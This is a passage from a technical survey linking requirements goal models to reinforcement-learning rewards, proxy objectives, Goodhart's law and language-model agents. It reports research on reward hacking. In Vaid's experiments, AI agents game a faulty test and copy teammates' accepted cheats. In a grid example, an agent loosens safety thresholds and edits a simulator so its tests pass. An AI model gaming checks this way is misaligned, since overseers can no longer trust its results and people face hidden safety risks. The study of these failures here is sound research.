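If the program stops once x is true, W = 0 and V ≈ 85. If it always undoes x, W = −5 + 0.9V and V ≈ 386, so the loop is worth more than four times as much as stopping.

Elrakaiby and colleagues intend unconditional Achieve requirements for conditions that a system should achieve repeatedly, such as table 1 paying in a restaurant. The payment loop is harmless because the table can pay again only after new customers have come in and ordered.

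The danger arises when the program can undo the condition it is rewarded for reaching. Suppose the robot is required to be at table 1 if the customers there have asked to order, but has no deadline. It could drive to the table, earn the reward, leave without taking the order, and return for another reward because the customers are still waiting. Analysts can look for such loops by asking who can make each target condition false again, and whether anybody benefits each time it becomes true.

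The obvious remedy is to give the reward only once. *Optimal by Design* has a keyword for this, `reward_once`, but only for three types of Maintain requirement with a limited duration. For an Achieve requirement, an engineer could add a variable that records the first success, and apply the requirement only while that variable is false. The variable has to be part of the state, because otherwise the same step would sometimes give a reward and sometimes not.

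Engineers can also end the episode, the run over which rewards add up, at the first success. This prevents the loop but also cuts off all later rewards. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step for staying in the dining room and 5 for a delivery that ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the best policy is never to deliver.

Loops can also come from rewards for progress, which engineers add because a program that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may never find it. If a robot gains points for approaching a table and loses none for backing away, it can earn points by driving back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999 with potential-based shaping. An engineer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the table, and adds this reward to each step from s to s′:

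F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 1 where the condition is true and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, achieving the condition gives a shaping reward of 0.9. Undoing it one step later gives −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so the loop adds nothing. Over an endless run, the discounted shaping rewards always sum to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the program does. Shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot fix a main reward that the program already receives for each repetition. The goal still needs its own reward, given only once, and shaping makes that reward easier to find.

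### Strict goals as weights or constraints

In *Optimal by Design*, the reward for a step is the sum of the rewards for the requirements satisfied on that step, minus a penalty for the action. If staying in the dining room earns 10 per step, a robot that leaves for one moment loses 20, because it earns nothing for staying on either the step out or the step back. Another requirement with a reward above 20 can make leaving worthwhile, even though leaving violates the Maintain goal.

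Alur and colleagues' 2026 article *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* describes the same difficulty for a warehouse robot. If the robot earns rewards only for avoiding obstacles, it might never move, and if the task has too much weight, it may take dangerous shortcuts. Suppose it has three possible behaviours, with these invented figures:

| Behaviour | Boxes per hour | Collisions per hour |
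|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |
| Careful route | 20 | 0.01 |
| Shortcut | 30 | 0.5 |

If each box adds 10 to the reward and each collision subtracts w, the careful route scores 200 − 0.01w per hour and the shortcut 300 − 0.5w. The shortcut scores highest if w is below about 204, and standing still scores highest if w is above 20,000. A penalty of 1,000 lies between these limits, so the careful route scores highest. But if the company raises the reward per box to 100 before a holiday, the shortcut scores highest for any penalty below about 2,040, and the robot would start to take it even though nobody has changed the safety goal.

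Constrained optimisation keeps the collisions out of the sum:

maximise E[reward for boxes] subject to E[collisions per hour] ≤ 0.02

E stands for the expected value. Now the robot can't use the shortcut all the time, however much a box is worth. Many algorithms for such problems turn the limit back into a penalty but adjust its weight until the limit holds, so people only have to choose the limit. Stakeholders can debate a limit of 0.02 collisions per hour more easily than a weight of 1,000, and analysts can trace the limit to a goal.

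A limit on an average still permits some trade-offs, since the robot could take the shortcut 2% of the time and stay just within 0.02 collisions per hour. If no violation is acceptable, engineers can block unsafe actions directly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews this technique, called shielding. A shield enforces a safety rule while the program runs and can come with a proof of safety that relies on a model of the surroundings. In a goal model, the shield would be another responsible party with its own domain assumptions, such as that its sensors detect every obstacle.

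Behavioural goals are candidates for constraints or shields, while softgoals such as smooth driving can be terms in the reward sum.

### What a single reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. They represent a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They proved that a reward and a discount factor, both of which may depend on the latest step, can reproduce the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

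1. **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
4. **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
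5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which does not depend on the histories.

Conditions 1 to 4 are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee that some reward function exists, but calculating the reward may require the entire history. Condition 5 ensures that it can be calculated from the latest step alone.

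Giving safety absolute priority violates continuity, which requires that when A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is 30 delivered boxes, B is 20 delivered boxes and C is a collision that injures somebody. If stakeholders refuse to accept any chance of C for the sake of ten more boxes, no such gamble exists, so no reward function can express their goal.

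A limit on probability can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a company rejects any plan with a collision risk above 5% and chooses the remaining plan that delivers the most boxes on average. Plan A delivers 10 boxes with no risk, and plan B delivers 12 with a risk of 8%, so the company chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot works that day. Plan B's risk falls to 4%, which is acceptable, and it delivers 6 boxes on average compared with 5 for A, so the company chooses B.

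Weights can still work in a particular environment, as the penalty of 1,000 did before the holiday. The theorem concerns rewards that match a ranking of all possible histories, whatever the environment.

Condition 5 also explains why rewarding a goal only once requires memory. Let t be a step that achieves a goal that counts only once. Achieving it again after t adds nothing, so γ(t) would have to be 0, which amounts to ending the episode. But if the robot should also recharge its battery after t, γ(t) cannot be 0. An engineer can resolve the contradiction by adding a record of the first success to the robot's observations.

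Bowling and colleagues extend their analysis to designers who want a separate program to pursue their goals, which is the usual situation in requirements engineering. Stakeholders who disagree may not have one complete ranking, and combining their requirements into a single sum imposes such a ranking on them.

### Learning from logical specifications

In specification-guided reinforcement learning, engineers state the task as a logical formula. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in a tutorial with the same title as the 2026 article, argue that hand-written rewards mix up two jobs, stating the task and guiding the learner. For a robot that has to reach a place g without touching an obstacle o, the formula is

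Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o

In KAOS, these would be an Achieve goal and an Avoid goal. The learner tries to maximise the probability that a run satisfies the formula, so reaching g a second time adds nothing, and reaching g can't make up for a collision in the same run.

Many methods still translate the formula into a reward so they can use standard learning algorithms. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can fail even for "eventually reach g". If the environment's transition probabilities are unknown, no discounted reward is guaranteed to have an optimal policy that also maximizes the probability of reaching g.

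Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. The first reaches g immediately half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. The second leads to a state from which the program reaches g with probability ε at each step, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Suppose every step at g earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If ε is 0.01, the first action is worth 4.5 and the second only about 0.74. The second scores higher only if ε is above about 0.11. Raising γ lowers this threshold, but for any fixed γ, the first action still scores higher when ε is small enough.

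Alur and colleagues show that long-run average rewards solve the problem for the goals of reaching a state or staying safe. They use a reward machine, a finite state machine that sets the reward for each step, much like the status variables in *Optimal by Design*. Once the program has reached g, the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step, so the long-run average is 1 if the program ever reaches g, however late, and 0 otherwise. But no single machine of this kind works in all environments for the goal of returning to g infinitely often.

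Setting a deadline removes the difficulty of translating a goal into a reward function. If the program has a fixed number of steps, engineers can give a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the goal's formula and 0 otherwise. The expected reward then equals the probability of success. Goals without a deadline are also unrealizable in KAOS, so analysts have two reasons to set a deadline for an Achieve goal before anyone writes a reward function.

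One reward at the end of a long task gives a program little to learn from. Jothimurugan and colleagues' DIRL algorithm divides the formula into subtasks, trains a policy for each and searches for the sequence with the highest probability of success. In one task, a robot has to visit either of two corners, C1 or C2, and then B, but there is no direct path from C2 to B. Suppose the robot reaches C1 in 90% of attempts and C2 in 99%, and then reaches B in 80% of attempts from C1 and 5% from C2. An algorithm that focuses on the first reward would send the robot to C2. DIRL compares the overall probabilities of success, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 through C1 and 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 through C2, and sends it to C1.

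The subtasks resemble a goal model in which the two corners form an OR-refinement and the legs of each route form an AND-refinement. Van Lamsweerde's rule for successive subgoals uses the same multiplication. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that DIRL outperformed earlier methods on complex navigation and robot-arm tasks, although it does not guarantee the best policy.

These methods assume that a program can determine whether each condition in the formula is true. A robot that recognises obstacles with a camera needs a learned component, which makes errors. The formula can also be incomplete. Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, writes that coarse or under-specified formulas and the resources needed to enforce safety at scale often limit the approach in practice.

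### Rewards from goal models

Little recent work derives rewards from goal models. Most research on specifications and rewards starts from a formal description, such as a formula, rather than from stakeholders' goals. For example, *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses specifications as rewards, as training curricula and for diagnosis. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) comes closer to goal modelling. Its method, AutoSpec, refines a specification so that any run satisfying the new version also satisfies the original, much as subgoals in KAOS must entail their parent goal.

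Bennaceur and colleagues start from a KAOS model, but no part of their self-braking car learns by acting, so it needs no reward. Elrakaiby and colleagues compared their policies with a planner rather than with policies based on hand-written rewards. It is therefore unclear whether compiling rewards from a goal model leads to fewer mistakes than writing them by hand.

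## Proxy objectives and why they fail under optimisation

A team can translate a requirement into a reward without mistakes and still train a program to do the wrong thing, because the reward has to depend on something a computer can record, which may only be a proxy for what stakeholders want. For example, an ambulance service can't directly reward a dispatching program for reaching patients, but it can reward the program each time a crew presses the "arrived" button.

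In a goal model, a proxy objective like this is a refinement with a measurable subgoal. The measure M stands for the goal G under assumptions A:

A, M ⊨ G

Suppose G is that an ambulance reaches 95% of callers within 14 minutes, and M is that the service's records show this for 95% of calls. A must then include the claims that crews press the button when they arrive, that the clock starts when the caller gets through, and that no call is missing from the records. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde calls arguments of this form satisfaction arguments and considers them an important and often neglected part of a requirements engineer's job.

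The relation above is enough to judge a finished system, but optimisation requires stronger assumptions. A training program compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest M, so the assumptions A must imply that a policy with a higher M always serves G at least as well. Assumptions this strong are much less likely to be true.

### Mismatch, drift and gaming

The assumptions behind a measure can fail in three ways:

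| Fault | What happens to A | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | A was false from the start | The records leave out callers who give up and drive to hospital |
| Drift | A was true when the team chose M, but stops being true | A new radio system delays the signal from the button by a minute |
| Gaming | Optimising M makes A false | Crews judged by their recorded times press the button at the end of the street |

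Engineers can look for a mismatch before training by comparing the proxy M with the goal G in existing data. Drift appears only after deployment, so they have to keep checking. Gaming is the hardest to anticipate, because data from before M became a target come from people and programs that weren't yet rewarded for scoring well on it. Gaming doesn't require any intention to cheat, since training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, including loops that earn the same reward repeatedly.

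A system can also cause drift itself. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' behaviour and therefore the data it learns from. Something similar could happen to the hypothetical travel-time predictor. If it underestimates an ambulance's journey time, the service sends that ambulance and records the error, but if it overestimates the time, the service sends another ambulance and the next training set contains no evidence of the mistake.

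### Health cost in place of health need

One of the best-documented mismatches comes from American healthcare. Many health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They chose these patients using commercial software that predicted how much each one would cost in the coming year. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

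Here G is that the patients with the greatest health needs get the extra help, M is that the patients with the highest predicted costs get it, and A is that equally ill patients cost about the same. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested A with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. They faced more barriers to care and received less of it.

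The program's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median risk score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of risk scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the score for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would find little wrong. The third row shows that Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The program did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data would have changed nothing.

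Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients among automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained models that differed only in their label. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

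Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors could consider any patient above the 55th percentile of risk, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Picking the same share of patients from each band of scores at random would have made that figure 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have made it 26.9%.

There were reasons for choosing cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and an actuarial society's review of ten widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. A goal model would have had to list "reduce spending" and "help the sickest patients" separately, so someone could have asked which goal the score was for.

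The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the new label reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, the company behind the product, to show that the product did not discriminate or else stop using it. Government Technology reported that the company replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost. The reply was accurate but concerned M, while the regulators were worried about A.

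Later researchers have tried to detect such labels early. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have accepted cost as a reliable measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels across groups. Its developers report that it identified the least biased label in the same healthcare data from a sample of 1,024 patients. They already knew which label was suspect, so this is an easier test than finding an unknown mismatch.

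When a model is trained on a proxy, giving it more information can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests and only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there detect a larger share of them. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model given the neighbourhood as an input therefore predicts arrests better and can predict crime worse. For models that are linear in the extra input, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that leaving it out improves prediction of the true outcome if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Developers can calculate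 the correlation with the proxy, but they usually have to assume the correlation with the true outcome, since they don't observe that outcome.

### Why more optimisation can make things worse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In terms of M, A and G, the argument for it has five steps:

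1. M entails G only where A holds.
2. A holds for the policies people had in mind when they chose M, but not for every possible policy.
3. The program ranks policies by M alone, so it does not avoid policies for which A fails.
4. The more policies the program tries, the more likely it is to find one for which A fails and M is very high.
5. M can therefore rise while G falls.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. It requires that such policies exist and that the program can find them. If they exist, they can dominate the result even when they are rare.

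In an invented example, 999 of every 1,000 dispatch policies are ordinary. Their recorded on-time share is the same as the real one and lies anywhere between 70% and 90%, with all values equally likely. The remaining policy exploits a fault in the records and has a recorded share of 99% but a real share of 60%. A developer tries some policies at random and keeps the one with the highest recorded share:

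| Policies tried | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average recorded share (M) | Average real share (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | 91% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 96% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 99% | 60% |

At first, optimisation improves both M and G. Beyond about 100 policies, M keeps rising while the service gets much worse. An engineer who checked the records against reality for 100 random policies would have a 90% chance of finding no discrepancy. Validating a measure on ordinary behaviour therefore gives little evidence of how it will perform as a target.

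Maier and colleagues describe recent mathematical work on when this reversal happens. It depends largely on whether very large errors in M are more common than very high values of G. If they are, further optimisation of M becomes useless or harmful; otherwise, it keeps helping. In the invented example, an exploit adds 39 points to the record, while the best and worst ordinary policies differ by only 20.

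Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any respect that the objective leaves out. But the proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions, and nobody can measure the errors without measuring G. An ambulance service can measure G for a sample of calls, while a company whose goal is to "satisfy human preferences" has no comparable way to check. The concern is therefore better founded for the company, though it is still a judgement about an unknown distribution.

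### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the problem a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. A proxy M is hackable with respect to G if the program can choose between two policies, π and π′, for which

M(π) < M(π′) and G(π) > G(π′)

The measure M is hackable because at least one switch between policies raises it and harms the goal. Suppose that under policy π, crews press the button themselves to record their arrival, and 84% of calls are on time both in the records and in reality. Under π′, the software records an arrival as soon as an ambulance is within 500 metres. The software then often picks ambulances on the wrong side of the river, so 92% of calls are on time in the records but only 80% in reality.

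An unhackable proxy would satisfy the stronger assumption that optimisation requires, but the condition is very strict. Imagine a service with three dispatch rules, scored in arbitrary units:

| Rule | M | G |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 1 |
| Z | 10 | 10 |

M and G rank the three rules in the same order, so M is unhackable if these are the only options. M becomes hackable if the service can also choose a rule at random each day. If it uses Z on 40% of days and X on the others, it averages 4 on both scales. Switching to Y every day would then raise M to 5 but lower G to 1.

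Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the program can use any randomised policy, M is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as G does, or if M or G gives every policy the same score. This is because both totals are weighted sums of how often the program is in each situation. Outside these two cases, some small change in those frequencies increases one total and decreases the other. With a finite list of policies, as in the table, other unhackable proxies exist.

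The theorem rules out a general guarantee for nearly all proxies, but it doesn't predict that a particular system will fail. A program that maximised M in the last example would choose Z, which is also best for G. Hackability means only that a harmful switch exists, not that it does much harm or that training will lead to it.

### Reward hacking among AI agents

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how it spreads among AI agents, which are language-model systems that plan and act through tools, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code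 anyway or report the fault.

Some of the experiments placed agents in teams with a shared record of each member's earlier submissions:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any submissions were in the record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

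The faulty test was a mismatch, because passing the tests never corresponded to correct code. But agents did not always exploit it, and Vaid traced much of the difference in cheating to one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and saw this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and no such sentence. The test was equally faulty for both groups, but announcing it as the criterion for success led many more agents to game it.

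Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. A team that detects an exploit should therefore remove it from what other agents can read, rather than just mark it as rejected.

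Results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 always followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These rates do not estimate how often agents cheat at ordinary work, because every problem had a test that honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A Google DeepMind simulation described in the newsletter Import AI (2026) had no planted cheat. In it, 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found an exploit in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions. Some agents later objected to the exploit, also without prompting.

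### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider what happens if a very capable agent optimises a proxy that scores only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

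Anyone who noticed this exploit could rule it out. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible exploits to exclude them all in advance, and they prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain. In their simplest case, a share s of all outcomes is safe, and each outcome is attainable with probability p. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability v or more (where v is greater than s), the proxy needs at least this many bits:

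(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

The bracketed expression grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p reflects the need for alternatives, because the designer doesn't know in advance which safe outcomes the agent can reach.

If 1% of outcomes are safe, each is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. This is a lot of information about someone's preferences, but it is obtainable. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes because they assume that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. But the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a complete description of one is, and an outcome with a long description can still be easy to recognise as safe.

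The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The result therefore shows how competence could make a flawed objective dangerous, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether real objectives are that flawed.

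### Three proposed remedies

**Limiting optimisation.** In the table of dispatch policies, a developer who stopped after trying 10 policies would have a better service than one who tried 1,000. Marklund and colleagues proved more generally that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing that much information and a limit on optimisation with which the agent does better than an uninformed one. In practice, developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point.

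The theorem does not identify the proxy or the limit. Maier and colleagues object that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, since that would require a formula for G. But a team that can audit G on a sample can detect the turning point during training. The ambulance developer could check 100 real journeys after each round and would easily notice a policy with a recorded share of 99% and a real share of 60%. This works only if people can observe G soon enough and a temporary failure is acceptable, so a team can't rely on it for the electricity grid.

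Instead of writing an objective, developers can train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. The resulting score is another proxy. Using it assumes, among other things, that people judged the outputs correctly and that the model extends their judgements to new cases. Marklund and colleagues' theorem also applies to learned objectives that developers fix before the agent starts work. Marklund and colleagues see more promise in updating the objective continually, with the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

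In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that any fixed representation of values will eventually fail. For example, a model might learn to be "transparent" by giving clear explanations, and later become able to give clear ones that don't reflect how it reached its answer. This is a case of drift, because the assumption that clear explanations are faithful no longer holds. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools under external monitoring, which describes a travel-time predictor better than an autonomous agent.

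The new health label shows that replacing a poor measure can fix most of a mismatch. A more ambitious approach is to use many measures at once. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a self-driving car trained to imitate people. The car can improve its average score by predicting routine driving more precisely while getting worse at rare hazards. They propose a collection of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of examples and threshold for an acceptable loss. Once the car satisfies the imitation requirement, imitating people better can no longer make up for collisions.

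Developers could train on some of the requirements and test on others, much as they keep some examples out of training. A system that has merely exploited the training requirements should do badly on the new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many new requirements are enough for a reliable test. Their simplest procedure estimates the difference in average squared violation, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the training requirements and new ones. To be within 0.1 of the true difference with 95% confidence, it uses 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples each, whereas the whole KAOS model for the suspect-prioritisation tool had only 557 goals.

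The calculation also assumes that developers draw requirements at random from everything that matters. But they write down the requirements they think of, so the ones they forget are missing from both the training set and the test set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions remains an open problem.

### What a goal model contributes

A reward function contains M but not G or A. A goal model can record all three, so engineers know what else to measure. For the ambulance service, they could check the assumption that crews press the button on arrival by comparing a monthly sample of button presses with the vehicles' satellite positions. In the healthcare case, writing down the assumption that equally ill patients cost the same would have suggested a check the hospital could make with its own records. Nobody has tested whether analysts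 would have written down that assumption without hindsight.

Data alone may not settle whether A is true. Kusner and Loftus point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that many different causal explanations can fit the same dataset, so modellers also need experiments and expert knowledge. For instance, the service could send observers with some crews to find out why the button and the satellite give different results.

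Obstacle analysis helps analysts find conditions under which A fails, but it mostly assumes that the choice of measure does not affect how likely those conditions are. In the Warsaw landing, for example, the obstacle was water on the runway, which van Lamsweerde attributes to "mother Nature". Rain does not become more likely because engineers use wheel rotation to measure movement. An optimiser, however, is more likely to produce a condition if that condition raises M.

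Van Lamsweerde has a separate method for systems with an opponent. Analysts start with an anti-goal, which is something an attacker wants, often the negation of a security goal. They refine it until they reach conditions that the attacker can observe or control. One of his examples is a thief who wants both the number and the PIN of a bank account. Banks block repeated PIN attempts on one account, but the thief can try the same PIN on many account numbers, as happened in a real attack. The countermeasure is a new goal to prevent such repeated checks.

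He developed anti-goals for attackers such as thieves and terrorists. Extending them to optimisers is an inference, but the steps carry over naturally. The anti-goal for a dispatching program would be that the records show an arrival in time although no ambulance has arrived:

| Way to satisfy the anti-goal | What the program must control | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Record the arrival early | The arrival signal | Take the time from a satellite tracker that the program can't change |
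| Close a late incident and reopen it as a new one | The creation of incident records | Start the clock from the telephone system |
| Classify a late call as non-urgent | The call's category | Let only call-takers set the category |

Each countermeasure takes something out of the program's control, which is one of the two tactics van Lamsweerde recommends specifically against attackers. The other is to hide the weakness from them, which the service could do by keeping the choice of audited calls secret from the program.

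An optimiser differs from a thief in two ways. First, it optimises M rather than trying to make G fail, so it will use an exploit only if the exploit raises M, which makes some anti-goals irrelevant. Second, it can discover facts by trial and error that no analyst has put in the goal model, such as a bug in the simulator. Van Lamsweerde treats an attacker who knows everything in the goal model as the worst case, which may be too mild for an optimiser.

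### Unknown assumptions and wrongly learned goals

A goal model can't list an assumption that nobody has thought of. The assumption about equal costs may seem obvious now, but the industry used cost as a label for years. Anti-goals and audits of G reduce the problem, and the audits can reveal a failure before anyone understands its cause.

Another failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when M, A and G are all correct. A model learns to pursue a different goal from the one its training objective rewards, because the two could not be told apart in training. Maier and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues (2022) on this problem and describe a related error in image recognition. A vision model that has seen insects mostly on leaves may associate leaves with insects, then fail to recognise an insect against another background.

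The ambulance service could have the same problem even with a perfect reward. Suppose a program earns 1 point for each ambulance that really arrives within 14 minutes, and in all the training data the closest ambulance was also the fastest. "Send the fastest ambulance" and "send the closest ambulance" then earn the same reward in training. If the program has learned the second rule and a bridge closes, it will keep sending ambulances from just across the river. It is competently following a rule that earned the same reward as the intended one, not exploiting a badly chosen measure.

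The reward is already right, so changing it would not help. Engineers need situations where the two rules lead to different choices, such as simulated calls with the bridge closed. They can derive some of these from a goal model that lists open roads as a domain assumption, but they still have to guess which wrong rule the program might have learned.

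## Specifying goals for language-model agents

An engineer who wants an AI agent to send the fastest ambulance, even when another one is closer, can write that in the agent's instructions. The specification S is then a text that a language model interprets. It can be a prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), a description of a tool the agent may use, or a statement the model's developer published about how its models should behave.

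Engineers can change a prompt in minutes without labelled data, but the prompt alone doesn't determine what the agent does. The same prompt can lead to different actions with another model or on another run of the same model. Showing that D, S ⊨ R therefore requires the further domain assumption that the model interprets the prompt as its writers meant it. An agent told to send the "fastest" ambulance might pick the vehicle with the highest top speed instead of the one that would arrive first.

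KAOS analysts have dealt with this kind of assumption before. London's printed mobilisation orders were also instructions that somebody had to follow, and crews took other ambulances than the ones the orders named. For a hypothetical dispatch agent, most GORE concepts still apply:

| Concept | Example for a dispatch agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An ambulance intervenes within 14 minutes | Nothing |
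| Refinement | Locate the call, choose an ambulance, send the order | The agent may choose other steps while it runs |
| Realizability | The agent can read locations and send orders through its tools | Engineers must also test whether the model uses the tools reliably |
| Avoid goal | Never cancel an ambulance that is on its way | A prompt can only ask for this, but removing the cancel tool enforces it |
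| Obstacle | The agent mistakes a caller's words for an instruction | Engineers discover many obstacles only by running the agent |
| Softgoal | Speak calmly to callers | The model interprets "calmly" itself, without a metric |

Researchers disagree about how much of the method has to change.

### i* and the code around the model

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yijun Yu, 2026) applies i* to agents almost unchanged. (Eric Yu, a different person, created i*.) The paper's model has five actors: the user, the agent system, the company that supplies the language model, the tool suppliers, and the operator. The user depends on the agent to carry out tasks, and the operator depends on it for security, monitoring and cost control.

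The analyst then looks for tasks that serve a functional goal and also affect a softgoal. On a diagram, the two goals and the shared task below them form a V. The task of calling the language model is part of four Vs because it affects security, cost, reliability and the operator's ability to see what the agent is doing. Programmers tend to handle such concerns separately in every part of a program. Yu proposes that they instead write the code once, as an aspect, which runs automatically before, after or around a task.

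Yu describes 12 aspects, four of them specific to agents. One checks every file path, command and web domain against a list before a tool runs. Another blocks further calls to the model once the agent has used up its budget. A third scans inputs for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The fourth records each action and the request that led to it.

Yu tested the analysis on ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, and found 28 Vs. The framework had three separate implementations of limits on how often an agent may act. In a reconstruction with eight functions, one existing aspect and eight one-line annotations replaced about 195 lines of code. ZeroClaw grew from 91 to 200 files in a week, but for most concerns, the share of files that dealt with them hardly changed, so the new code was repeating the old pattern.

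Yu counted these files with keyword searches, which exaggerated the problem. In samples checked by hand, 80% of the matches for security were correct, but only 32% of those for file paths were, so about 22 files check paths rather than 68. Yu also reports finding no defences against prompt injection, but mentions elsewhere that the latest version had added some. The study covers one framework and doesn't measure whether the aspects prevent any harm.

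The method transfers easily because aspects are ordinary code. However an agent interprets its prompt, it can't run a forbidden command through a tool that checks each command against the list. But an aspect that blocks access to the incident log doesn't help the agent choose a suitable ambulance.

### Compiling goals into a prompt

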